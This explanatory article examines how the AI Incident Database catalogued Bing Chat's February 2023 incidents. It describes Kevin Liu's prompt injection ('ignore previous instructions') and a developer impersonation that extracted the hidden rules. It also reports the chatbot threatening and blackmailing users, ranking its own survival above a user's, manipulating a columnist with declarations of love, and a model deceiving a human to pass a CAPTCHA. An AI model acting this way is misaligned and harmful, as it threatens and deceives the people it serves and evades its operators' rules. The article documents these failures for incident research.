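# How the AI Incident Database recorded Bing Chat's misbehaviour in February 2023

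## What did Bing Chat do, and how does the database turn such an event into a record?

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting the next word) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and could search the web while writing an answer. Within ten days, early users had published conversations in which its replies contained obvious factual errors, rebukes to people who pointed them out, threats against two named men and a declaration of love to a newspaper columnist.

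The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Its editors compile it from published reports, mostly press articles, and number each event so that engineers and researchers can find and cite it. They entered the Bing Chat episode under several numbers.

### The first ten days

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on Tuesday 7 February, as Mollman (2023) records in *Fortune*, and began letting in testers from a waiting list. In the launch demonstration, the chatbot compared products, planned a trip and summarised a company's accounts. Dmitri Brereton later checked those answers against their sources, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reported the results in *Bing*, a running account of the episode from 15 February. The worst errors were in a financial comparison of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon, where many of the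 figures were invented. The chatbot put Lululemon's diluted earnings per share at $1.65, when the company had reported $2.00. Willison also repeated a complaint that the chatbot had described a cordless vacuum cleaner as having a 16-foot cord, but withdrew it on learning that a corded version exists.

On Wednesday 8 February, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu obtained the chatbot's hidden instructions, which Microsoft placed before every conversation to tell the chatbot how to behave. He used prompt injection, which means typing something that gets a language model to disregard such instructions. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) explains that this is possible because the model processes the hidden instructions and the user's messages as a single document, which it tries to continue. Liu told the chatbot to ignore previous instructions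 and write out what was at the beginning of the document above, and it produced Microsoft's text. By Friday that wording had stopped working, but Liu soon found another that worked.

Liu's list might have been a fabrication, because a language model can invent a list of rules as easily as it can repeat one. On 9 February Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained the same list by a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer, and a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on 14 February that it was genuine. The instructions gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and forbade it to disclose the name. They described the rules as "confidential and permanent" and called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Users adopted "Sydney" as the name for the persona that tended to appear in long conversations.

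Over the following weekend, complaints shifted from the chatbot's errors to its manners. On 12 February a Reddit user asked it where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had opened the previous December, but the chatbot replied that it was not yet out, and when the user objected, it repeatedly insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, told the user "You have not been a good user", and finally demanded an apology. Willison concluded that the screenshots were probably not fake, because they resembled so many other examples and the poster's history looked ordinary. Pringle (2023) reports in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* that when *Fortune* asked Microsoft about the exchange, a spokesperson did not dispute it and said the company expected mistakes during a preview.

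Von Hagen had meanwhile posted the hidden instructions on Twitter. Five days later, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It could search the web, so it could find his tweets. In the reply that Willison reproduces, the chatbot searched for von Hagen's name, mentioned his university and follower count, and noted that he had recently tweeted about the rules. Von Hagen had also asked whether protecting those rules mattered more to it than not harming him. "My rules are more important than not harming you", it replied, and later added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It ended with a warning that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, and a smiling emoji.

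*Time* quotes a milder version, in which von Hagen is a threat to the chatbot's "integrity and confidentiality" rather than the "integrity and safety" of Willison's text. In his own tweets, @marvinvonhagen (2023) quotes lines from both versions, and another about having to choose between his survival and the chatbot's: "I would probably choose my own". He seems to have asked the question more than once and received different answers, as normally happens with such models.

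The second target was Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. He posted a screen recording in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", among other threats, before the message vanished. In another post, @sethlazar (2023) described a death threat made "for exposing its plans to @kevinroose", so that conversation presumably took place after Roose's article. Lazar saw the danger as a tool for manipulating people on a large scale, rather than a runaway machine.

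The conversation that made the episode famous took place on the evening of Tuesday 14 February. Kevin Roose (2023) describes two hours of it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, published in the *New York Times* on the 16th with a full transcript. Early on, the chatbot gave bland answers and refused to show its rules. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that a person hides, and asked the chatbot to speak for its own and to be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot said "this is not the real me" before giving the answer that contains its best-known line, "I want to be alive". Later, when Roose pressed for the most extreme acts such a self might want, the reply mentioned engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter deleted that message almost at once and replaced it with a generic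 error.

The chatbot's behaviour in the second hour is harder to attribute to Roose's questions. It wrote "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you" without any obvious invitation from him, and returned to the theme whenever he changed the subject. "You're married, but you love me", it wrote in one message. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave a competent answer with links, then more declarations of love. Roose conceded that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that most people would never use a search engine this way. He also wrote that he knew the chatbot was not sentient, and that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

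### Microsoft's explanations and the turn limits

Microsoft first explained Bing's behaviour on Wednesday 15 February, the day before Roose's article appeared, in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Most of the post is good news, including that Bing had testers in more than 169 countries and that 71% of the AI-powered answers users rated got a "thumbs up". In the section on chat, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes picks up the user's tone. Microsoft added that the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most users would never encounter it.

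On the same day, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the conversation with the chatbot was "part of the learning process". Scott did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but he thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed. He said the company might try limiting conversations.

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. A turn is one user question and the chatbot's reply. At the end of a session, the user had to clear the conversation and start again, which removed the earlier text from the model's context. Microsoft expected few people to mind, since only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

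Capping the length of conversations addresses only part of the complaint, though. One of the leaked instructions has the chatbot introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the start of a conversation, and the reply to von Hagen that Willison reproduces begins with those words. If the chatbot was following that instruction, it made the threat on the first turn, and a limit of five turns would not have prevented it.

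Microsoft raised the limits the next week to 6 turns a session and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 24 February it raised the daily limit to 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. Digital Trends (2023) quotes the 8 March announcement that allowed 10 turns a session and 120 a day. By 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), the limits were 300 turns a day and 30 a session, twice the length at which Microsoft had located the trouble in February.

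### From article to numbered record

The AIID was already more than two years old by then. Its founder, the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor, modelled it on two existing systems, which he described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). One was the aviation industry's shared database of accidents and near-accidents, which he credits with much of the fall in air deaths. The other was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known software security flaw a standard number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. McGregor argued that AI had neither, so companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. He wanted a product manager or an engineer to be able to look up what can go wrong "when someone deploys this system".

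The database began as a project of the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and help govern alongside civil-society groups, and it opened to the public in November 2020. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. McGregor is executive director and Daniel Atherton is lead editor, according to the database's own account of its staff. Anyone may submit a report, and the site encourages people to do so when in doubt, but most incidents come from a few people. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, anonymous submitters 156, and Khoa Lam, an editor when Bing Chat launched, 93. The collection held more than 300 incidents in late 2022 and more than 1,200 three years later, according to *The AI Incident Database* (2025), a note from Virginia Commonwealth University.

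The AIID distinguishes between reports and incidents. A report is one document, usually a news article. An incident is the event behind it, and its number links all the reports about it. McGregor's example is incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which then had 18 reports. He wanted many reports for each event because journalists disagree about what happened, the amount of coverage roughly measures public interest, and more text makes an event easier to find by searching. He also deliberately left incidents without titles, because he expected that descriptions would change and that companies and campaigners would never agree on a wording. By 2023, however, every Bing Chat record had a title and a short description, both written by an editor.

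*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current procedure, which is more detailed than the one used in 2023. An editor first stores the article, with its author, date and full text, and searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor opens a new record and writes a cautious title in the past tense and a description of roughly 500 characters. The editor also names the system's alleged developer, its alleged deployer (whoever put it to use) and the people or groups allegedly harmed. The date should be that of the event itself, with the article's publication date as a last resort. One editor told the AI Incident Database that finding the first date of harm can take a lot of research.

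The definitions of an incident that applied to Bing Chat were only months old. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The harm need only be alleged, and the editors do not investigate whether it took place. In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues explained that the decision usually depends on whether somebody is alleging something that meets the definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a near harm as an event that would have caused harm had outside circumstances not intervened, such as a self-driving car running a red light and hitting nobody.

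In October 2026, more than three years after the Bing Chat records, Atherton and McGregor published a guide that is stricter about chatbots than the 2022 definition was. Under the guide, a false or offensive reply is not an incident on its own. Editors should also look for something more, such as a person relying on the reply, psychological injury or repeated harmful interaction.

An issue is a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor and colleagues introduced the category because reports of risks without victims were accumulating in the review queue. Researchers had shown, for instance, that slight changes to a street sign could fool an image-recognition program, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness on a road. Such reports now go into a separate index.

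Variants address the opposite problem, too many events of the same kind. A variant is a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already on file. Editors can group it under the first incident without writing a new record. McGregor and colleagues had language models in mind, since a popular one can produce thousands of bad replies that no newspaper covers. In the December post, two months before Bing Chat arrived, they announced that they would soon begin indexing "bad generative text".

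A record can also include a company's response to the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes a response as a public, official statement from a party allegedly responsible for the system. It should normally cover what happened, why, and what the party is doing about it. An editor adds the response to the record with a label that distinguishes it from the journalism. Microsoft's notice about the five-turn limit has that label in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 477*, the record about Bing Chat's long conversations.

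None of these definitions mentions a product, so one launch can produce several records. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add an article to an existing record if it covers the same event, to consider a variant if a new event repeats the system, causes and harm of an old one, and to open a new record if the mechanism, the harm or the people involved differ in a way that matters. Bing Chat gave wrong earnings figures, leaked its instructions and threatened a student in one week, but these events had different mechanisms and, if they harmed anyone, harmed different people.

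The rule leaves much to the editors' judgement. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. They see no clear choice between recording it as one event and recording a separate incident for each family. Reporters also combine incidents from the same week in one story. Lam, who is listed as editor of the Bing Chat records for false answers, long conversations and threats, placed von Hagen and Lazar together in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*. A *Washington Post* article about von Hagen is filed both there and under long conversations.

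## What do the records and the two roundups say?

The AI Incident Database holds seven records of Bing Chat's behaviour in February 2023. Khoa Lam appears on each as the only editor.

| Number | Title | Incident date | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 | ChatGPT-Powered Bing Reportedly Had Problems with Factual Accuracy on Some Controversial Topics | 7 February | 5 |
| 470 | Bing Chat Response Cited ChatGPT Disinformation Example | 8 February | 2 |
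| 473 | Bing Chat's Initial Prompts Revealed by Early Testers Through Prompt Injection | 8 February | 1 |
| 477 | Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users | 14 February | 6 |
| 503 | Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users | 14 February | 7 |
| 504 | Bing Chat's Outputs Featured in Demo Video Allegedly Contained False Information | 8 February | 1 |
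| 511 | Microsoft's Bing Failed to Fetch Movie Showtimes Results Due to Date Confusion | 12 February | 4 |

The report counts add up to 26, but they cover only 22 different reports because three articles appear in more than one record. The *Washington Post* article of 17 February by De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (2023), is in records 477, 503 and 511. A *Vice* article about users' complaints is in 468 and 511, and an article from the Indian edition of *Business Insider* is in 503 and 511. The *Post*, *Vice* and *The Verge* supplied three reports each. Three more are Twitter entries, one is Microsoft's notice of the five-turn limit, and the other nine come from nine different publications, including the *New York Times* and a personal blog.

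These shared articles are almost the only links between the records. Each report's page lists every incident it belongs to, so a reader of the *Business Insider* piece can get from the threats to the quarrel about film times. The incident pages for 473, 503, 504 and 511 also list "similar incidents", chosen by textual similarity, but none of these is another Bing Chat record. For the threats, the first suggestion is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, and the second is a set of inappropriate replies that Gmail offered its users in 2015. Only four of the seven titles contain "Bing Chat", and the name Sydney appears in none of the titles or descriptions.

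### False answers

Four of the records concern false statements. The broadest is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 468*, which Lam describes in a single sentence about inaccuracy on "controversial matters", with two examples, an invented plot for a nonexistent film and the creation of conspiracy theories. The incident is dated to the day of the launch. That date probably comes from the earliest report, in which a *Washington Post* journalist tried the chatbot in Redmond that Tuesday. A *Vice* article from about a week later describes a general "misinformation problem" with the new search engine.

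Some of the other reports in 468 cover much more than factual accuracy. The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) collects exchanges from Reddit and Twitter, along with some that the site's own staff recorded. In one of these, the chatbot wrote that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams and could switch the cameras on and off without their knowledge. In others, it complained that Kevin Liu, the Stanford student who had extracted its hidden instructions, had "harmed me" and said "I should be angry at Kevin". When a user suggested that sharing such weaknesses might help to fix them, the chatbot accused the user of lying.

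*The Verge* warned that nobody could confirm all the conversations, since a chatbot answers the same question differently each time and Microsoft seemed to be changing this one continually. It still thought many of them were genuine, because there were so many, some came with screen recordings, and its staff had seen similar behaviour. It reasoned that the model had learned from web text that includes science fiction about rogue machines and "moody teenage blog posts", and so would follow a user who steered it towards that kind of story. This accounts well for the webcam tale, which came from a conversation that *The Verge*'s own staff had steered, but less well for a quarrel that began with a question about cinema times.

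The last report in 468 is The Verge's *Microsoft limits Bing chat to five replies* (2023), which is mostly about the turn limits. It also repeats Microsoft's admission that it did not "fully envision" people using the chat for "social entertainment".

The false answer in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 470* had a different cause. Reporters from the technology site TechCrunch put a query to Bing Chat, and it answered with disinformation about Covid that it had found in a news article. The article had printed the text, which ChatGPT wrote, as an example of the disinformation that such programs can produce, but Bing Chat cited it in support of the false claim. The second report, from *The Verge*, is about Bing Chat and Google's chatbot, Bard, citing each other's errors. A better language model might invent fewer film plots, but it would still need to tell a claim from a quotation of a claim,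 so there is a good case for giving this event its own number.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 504* covers the launch demonstration and is based on one report, Dmitri Brereton's blog post *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted*. Lam's description mentions false financial figures and non-existent features of a vacuum cleaner for pet hair. The financial errors are the stronger part of the description, because a version of the vacuum cleaner with a cord does exist. The record is dated 8 February, although Microsoft gave the demonstration on the 7th. Brereton also complained that "no one noticed" Bing's several wrong answers on stage, although everyone had noticed the one that Google's Bard gave in an advertisement.

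The remaining record of a false answer, *Incident 511*, is about the user who asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had come out in December 2022. Lam writes that the chatbot failed to find showtimes "for movies released in 2023" because it was confused about dates, and then "engaged in an erratic conversation with the user". The only report not found in another record is a tweet from @MovingToTheSun that summarises the exchange. Fortune (2023) printed the same tweet on 14 February.

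The confusion was odder than the description suggests. Business Insider's *Skynet, anyone?* (2023) quotes the chatbot giving the correct date, 12 February 2023, and then stating that this was before 16 December 2022. The chatbot told the user to expect a 10-month wait, which would be correct if the year were 2022, as it insisted elsewhere in the argument.

Lam's titles for 468, 503 and 504 include "reportedly" or "allegedly", but the title of 511 states the failure as fact. That seems justified, even though the original evidence is a stranger's screenshots, because the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins had the same quarrel with the chatbot when he asked about another film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*. It told him, "You are the one who is confused or delusional". His test is in the Verge article filed under 468. It looks like a clear variant of 511, but none of the seven records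 lists any variants.

### The leaked instructions and the long conversations

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 473* is the plainest record of the set. It has one report, the Ars Technica article on Liu's discovery, and a one-sentence description saying that early testers used prompt injection to reveal the chatbot's "built-in initial instructions". Lam calls these a list of statements governing "ChatGPT's interaction with users", which is imprecise because they governed Bing Chat. The incident's title doesn't include "reportedly", and the word is unnecessary because Microsoft had confirmed the list.

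Record 477 in the AI Incident Database covers Kevin Roose's conversation, but a reader could easily fail to recognise it because Lam does not mention Roose, the declarations of love or his marriage. Lam wrote that Bing Chat, in long conversations, tended "to make up facts and emulate emotions through an unintended persona". The word "Tentatively" in the title is odd, since the chatbot's conduct was not tentative. It presumably expresses Lam's own doubt about whether "hallucinated", the usual word for a model's inventions, was right for this behaviour.

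The six reports describe what happened much better. Roose's article comes first and gives the record its date, 14 February, the evening of his conversation. The second is Vice's *Bing Is Not Sentient, Does Not Have Feelings, Is Not Alive* (2023), whose title contradicts what the chatbot had told Roose about itself. The third, a *Washington Post* piece, reports that the chatbot told another journalist it could "feel or think things". The article by De Vynck and colleagues follows, then Microsoft's notice of the turn limit and a CNET story about it. Together, the six reports make this the only record in the set that covers the event, an argument about how to interpret it, and what the company did.

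### The threats, report by report

Record 503 has the most reports and best shows how an entry is put together. Lam writes in the AI Incident Database that users, "such as the person who revealed its built-in initial prompts" (Marvin von Hagen), reported the chatbot for "making death threats or declaring them as threats". The second phrase is awkward, but it means that the chatbot threatened users and also called them threats. It did both to von Hagen, describing him as a danger to itself and then warning him about what it might do. It made the death threat to the other named target, the philosopher Seth Lazar.

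The record has one date, 14 February, for two events, and it fits only von Hagen's. He obtained the hidden instructions on the 9th and, by Time's account, asked the chatbot about himself five days after posting them. Lazar's tweet, reproduced in The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023), is dated 16 February.

The two Twitter entries come first in the list. @marvinvonhagen's contains a one-line introduction, in which he says that Sydney "is not pleased", and five quotations from the chatbot. It leaves out his questions, so readers can't tell from the entry alone that he had asked about choosing between his survival and the chatbot's when it wrote its line about that choice. @sethlazar's entry combines several posts. It begins with his screen recording of the threat that vanished, continues with his warning about manipulation and the post about a death threat,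 and ends with an advertisement for a talk, for which he was "bubbling over with thoughts from my Sydney experience".

Of the five press articles, *Time*'s gives the fullest account of von Hagen. He asked the chatbot about himself because he and his friends had been joking about what AI systems probably thought of each of them. He told *Time* that he did not feel in personal danger, because the chatbot could do so little, but added, "I'm scared in the long term". *Time* also covers the wider dangers of such systems, relying largely on Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy called Sydney "a warning shot". In his view, training a model on human approval puts "a nice little mask" on something that nobody understands, and an unexpected prompt can pull the mask off.

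*Business Insider* quotes a much more specific threat than anything in von Hagen's own entry. "I'm not bluffing, Marvin von Hagen", the chatbot wrote, and said it could report his IP address and location to the authorities, publish his personal information, and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. The article frames the story with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and more than once raises the question of whether the chatbot is fighting for its survival. It also covers the *Avatar* quarrel, Roose's conversation and the turn limits, which Microsoft announced on 17 February, so it cannot have appeared before then.

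*The Register* was less impressed. It reported the threats to Lazar and the message that replaced them, in which the chatbot apologised for not knowing how to discuss the topic. But it found the threats "amusingly weird" compared with its main objection to the product, which was that the chatbot generates false information. It saw nothing in Microsoft's planned repairs that would fix this.

The remaining article, Blitz Quotidiano's *AI, artificial intelligence, is starting to scare* (2023), is Italian, and the database stores it in a machine translation that is hard to follow in places. One sentence seems to describe von Hagen threatening the chatbot, though in the original the chatbot presumably accused him of threatening it. The article repeats the webcam story and discusses Bing Chat alongside earlier chatbots that had misbehaved: Tay, the ethical adviser Ask Delphi, and Meta's BlenderBot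 3.

The seven reports all rest on two men's conversations with the chatbot, which both men published themselves. That is enough evidence for most of what the chatbot wrote, because von Hagen had screenshots, Lazar had a recording, and several newsrooms looked at the material without finding cause to doubt it. The evidence for the death threat is weaker. *Time*, *The Register*, *Blitz Quotidiano* and *Business Insider* quote no threat to kill anyone, although *Business Insider* has "death threats" in its headline. In the Twitter entries, the claim appears only in Lazar's summary that the chatbot "threatens to kill me", which does not quote the chatbot.

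### The roundups

Janet Schwartz and Khoa Lam covered these records in two monthly posts on the database's blog. *AI Incident Roundup* for February (Schwartz and Lam, 2023), posted on 20 March, summarised 12 new incidents that had occurred that month. Four were about Bing Chat (468, 470, 473 and 477), and no other product had more than one. The database had added 26 new records over the period, numbered 460 to 485, and the post lists the rest by number only.

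Each of the 12 incidents has a one-sentence answer to "What happened?". For the four Bing Chat incidents, that sentence is the record's description, word for word except for one added "the". Subscribers therefore read about "an unintended persona" that could "emulate emotions", but not about the columnist, his marriage or the chatbot's stated wish to be alive.

The same post's section on trends does not mention Bing Chat. Schwartz and Lam wrote about imitations of people's voices: a fake Joe Rogan selling a supplement, a fake President Biden, and a chatbot that could read out text in the voices of celebrities. They expected so many more of these that they proposed to file them as variants. Bing Chat's omission is a little surprising, because the database had announced variants with chatbots in mind only a few months earlier, and Bing Chat accounted for a third of the incidents summarised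 in the post. One possible reason is that the voice fakes formed a series involving several tools and culprits, while the Bing Chat records all came from one product in its first fortnight.

The roundups did not cover the threats until Schwartz and Lam's March *AI Incident Roundup* (2023), posted on 14 April. This edition gives less detail, listing its 17 new incidents (488 to 504) by title alone. Records 503 and 504 are under "LLMs & Chatbots", along with a report that GPT-4 had posed as a blind person to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The list gives no incident dates, so a reader who did not click through would naturally have assumed that Bing had threatened its users in March. The trends covered were deepfakes again, including a faked video of a school principal making racist threats, and the enforcement of privacy law. Chatbots come up under privacy because the Italian data protection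 authority had acted against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app.

The delay between event and roundup ranged from about five weeks to more than nine. In the February edition, it was 34 days for the long conversations, 40 for the Covid answer and the leaked instructions, and 41 for the launch-day inaccuracies. It was 59 days for the threats and 65 for the demonstration. A monthly newsletter always involves some delay, but the threats and the demonstration also missed the edition for the month in which they happened. *Time* and the *Washington Post* had published their articles about von Hagen well before 20 March.

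The numbering suggests that the database had not yet created the record of the threats, incident 503, by then. The highest incident number in the February post is 488, and the highest report number is 2749. *Time*'s article is report 2855, and the other reports in 503 whose numbers are known run up to 2897. If the database assigns numbers in filing order, the record probably dates from between 20 March and 14 April, at least five weeks after the event. The two *Verge* articles about Bing's manners and the turn limits are reports 2970 and 2971, so the editors seem to have added them to incident 468 later still. Subscribers who followed the link to 468 in March would have found fewer than five reports.

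Brereton's complaint about uneven attention also applies to the database in a small way. Google's error in its Bard advertisement became incident 467, and the February roundup summarised it and mentioned a fall in Google's share price. Microsoft's errors in a demonstration that week became incident 504, but subscribers received only its title, in mid-April.

Neither roundup includes the quarrel over *Avatar*, incident 511. Schwartz and Lam's April *AI Incident Roundup* (2023), published on 24 May, lists 21 incidents between 506 and 531 but omits 511 without explanation, along with 508, 510, 512 and 515. Their *AI Incident Roundup* for May and June (2023), published on 18 July, 156 days after the quarrel, includes a Bing Chat record, number 552, about the chatbot solving CAPTCHAs despite its safeguards.

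## What did the records miss or get wrong?

Besides a title and description, each record has fields for the system's alleged developer and deployer, the parties it allegedly harmed, and a category of risk. Several of the clearest mistakes about Bing Chat are in these fields.

| Record | Developer | Deployer | Harmed | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 468 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Microsoft | Bing users | False or misleading information |
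| 470 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | False or misleading information |
| 473 | OpenAI | (blank) | Microsoft | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 477 | OpenAI | (blank) | Microsoft | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| 503 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI, Marvin von Hagen, Seth Lazar, Bing Chat users | Exposure to toxic content |
| 504 | OpenAI | (blank) | Microsoft | False or misleading information |
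| 511 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Microsoft | Bing users | Lack of capability or robustness |

### Harmed parties and risk categories

Records 473, 477 and 504 wrongly leave the deployer blank. Microsoft deployed Bing Chat, and the other four records list it as the deployer. These three list Microsoft only as the victim of a system that OpenAI built. Their wording is identical, so the editor may have misread the form in the same way each time. A search for incidents with Microsoft as the deployer would return only four of the seven.

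Microsoft has a claim to be the harmed party in the AI Incident Database's record of the leaked instructions, since the text was confidential and its own. Its claim is much weaker in the record of the launch demonstration, because Microsoft prepared and presented that video and the people it could mislead were the viewers.

The strangest case is record 477, which does not mention Kevin Roose, even though he wrote in the *New York Times* that he had trouble sleeping after his conversation with Bing Chat. Record 503 does list von Hagen as harmed, but he told *Time* that he did not feel personally at risk.

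The risk categories come from a scheme associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which divides AI risks into seven domains and subdomains within them. A program used the scheme to classify the records, and it placed those from one chatbot's first ten days in five of the seven domains. "Overreliance" is a poor description of Roose's conversation with the chatbot, since he spent most of the second hour trying to change the subject. The category fits only if the risk is that users will treat the chatbot as a person.

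The program classified threats against two named men as toxic content, in the domain of discrimination and toxicity. It put the argument about cinema times for *Avatar*, record 511 in the AI Incident Database, under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A researcher who studied only the safety domain would therefore find the argument and miss the threats. The program did better with the leaked instructions, the only one of the seven events whose cause it classified as human and intentional.

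### The missing word

The word "manipulation" does not appear in any of the seven titles or descriptions, although several of the attached reports use it or something close to it. *The Register* called the chatbot "emotionally manipulative" in its opening sentence, and the tweet in record 511 describes it as "gaslighting" a user. *The Verge*'s article about an "emotionally manipulative liar" is filed under *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Reportedly Had Problems with Factual Accuracy on Some Controversial Topics*, where readers would expect to find reports of wrong answers.

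Roose told the chatbot that part of him suspected it of trying to manipulate him by "love-bombing", and it answered that it wanted to "love-learn" him instead. The AI Incident Database lists this conversation under the title *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users*. Few people remember the conversation for its hallucinations, though the title has some basis, because the chatbot did invent things that evening, including three Microsoft and OpenAI employees called Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, each with a funny story.

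The editors may have avoided the word "manipulative" on purpose. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, mentions a policy of not describing AI systems in human terms, and the word suggests an intention. Even under that policy, Khoa Lam, the records' editor, could have written that the chatbot told a married man he did not love his wife. Others did use the word, including Willison (2024), who subtitled *Notes from Bing Chat*, his look back at the episode, "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI".

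### Death threats, a vacuum cleaner and ChatGPT

In record 503 of the AI Incident Database, Lam wrote that users "such as the person who revealed its built-in initial prompts" reported death threats. That person is von Hagen, and none of the chatbot's quoted replies to him contains a death threat. The closest is its remark that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

The claim rests mainly on Lazar's summary of his own conversation. *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's AI news, describes another of his examples as a threat to "hunt down and kill users", which is also a summary, not a quotation. The description therefore links the death threats to the wrong man. The phrase "death threat" was already circulating as a joke. Futurism's *AI Threats* quotes a tweet by the entrepreneur Marc Andreessen about where people were when Sydney "issued her first death threat".

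Record 504 mentions "non-existent pet vacuums features", but one of them, the 16-foot cord, exists. The database's copy of dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) includes a note from Dmitri Brereton that another version of the vacuum cleaner, sold under the same name, has a cord and may well be noisy. Warren, in *Microsoft's Bing AI, like Google's, also made dumb mistakes during first demo*, found a written review and a video of the corded version and concluded that Bing had probably merged the two versions. Bing still cited the wrong source, an article that linked to the cordless model, but it didn't invent the cord. Record 468 also repeats Brereton's original complaint that the vacuum cleaner has no cord, without correction, through Vice's *Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem* (2023).

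The reports of financial errors were accurate. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, compared the chatbot's figures with the companies' earnings reports. The chatbot gave Gap an adjusted operating margin of 5.9%, but the reported figure was 3.9%, or 4.6% unadjusted. It also said Gap forecast sales growth in the low double digits, when the company expected a fall. Brereton found that the chatbot's figure for Gap's earnings per share, $0.42, appeared nowhere in Gap's earnings report, which gives $0.77, or $0.71 adjusted. The chatbot put Lululemon's operating margin at 20.7%, which was wrong whether the correct figure is Brereton's 19% or Gordon's adjusted 19.4%.

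The title of 468 uses the term "ChatGPT-powered", which was common shorthand in February 2023 but imprecise even then. ChatGPT is a separate OpenAI product, and *The Register* had reported that Bing used a newer and more powerful model. The Guardian's *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023) suggested it was GPT-3.5. Microsoft said in March that the model was GPT-4, but the title stayed the same. The distinction matters because ChatGPT had not been threatening people, and any explanation of Bing Chat's behaviour has to account for that difference.

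### One event too many, and several too few

The AI Incident Database's record 470 gives one date, 8 February, for two events. In the first, Bing Chat repeated Covid disinformation that researchers had obtained from ChatGPT. Lam writes only that reporters "issued a query", but the TechCrunch story, whose opening AllSides reproduces in *AI is eating itself* (2023), acknowledges that the behaviour was "in a way coerced", as in a security test.

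The second event took place six weeks later. When asked whether Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard, Bing Chat wrongly said that it had. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traces the error through a news article and a tweet to Bard's own false statement, which relied on a joke in an online forum. Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news*, by the journalist who wrote that news article, includes a tweet dated 22 March about Bing's answer. The February roundup had summarised record 470 two days earlier, so an editor must have added the *Verge* article to a finished record. In both events, the chatbot took an article about a falsehood as evidence for it. That makes the second event a natural variant, with its own date, but Lam's description does not mention it.

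The seven records omit other events from the same weeks. *AI #1* quotes an Associated Press story in which the chatbot compared the agency's reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. Writing this about a real person is arguably more serious than anything in the quarrel over *Avatar*. Warren mentions a *PCWorld* report that Bing was teaching people ethnic slurs, a problem Microsoft then corrected.

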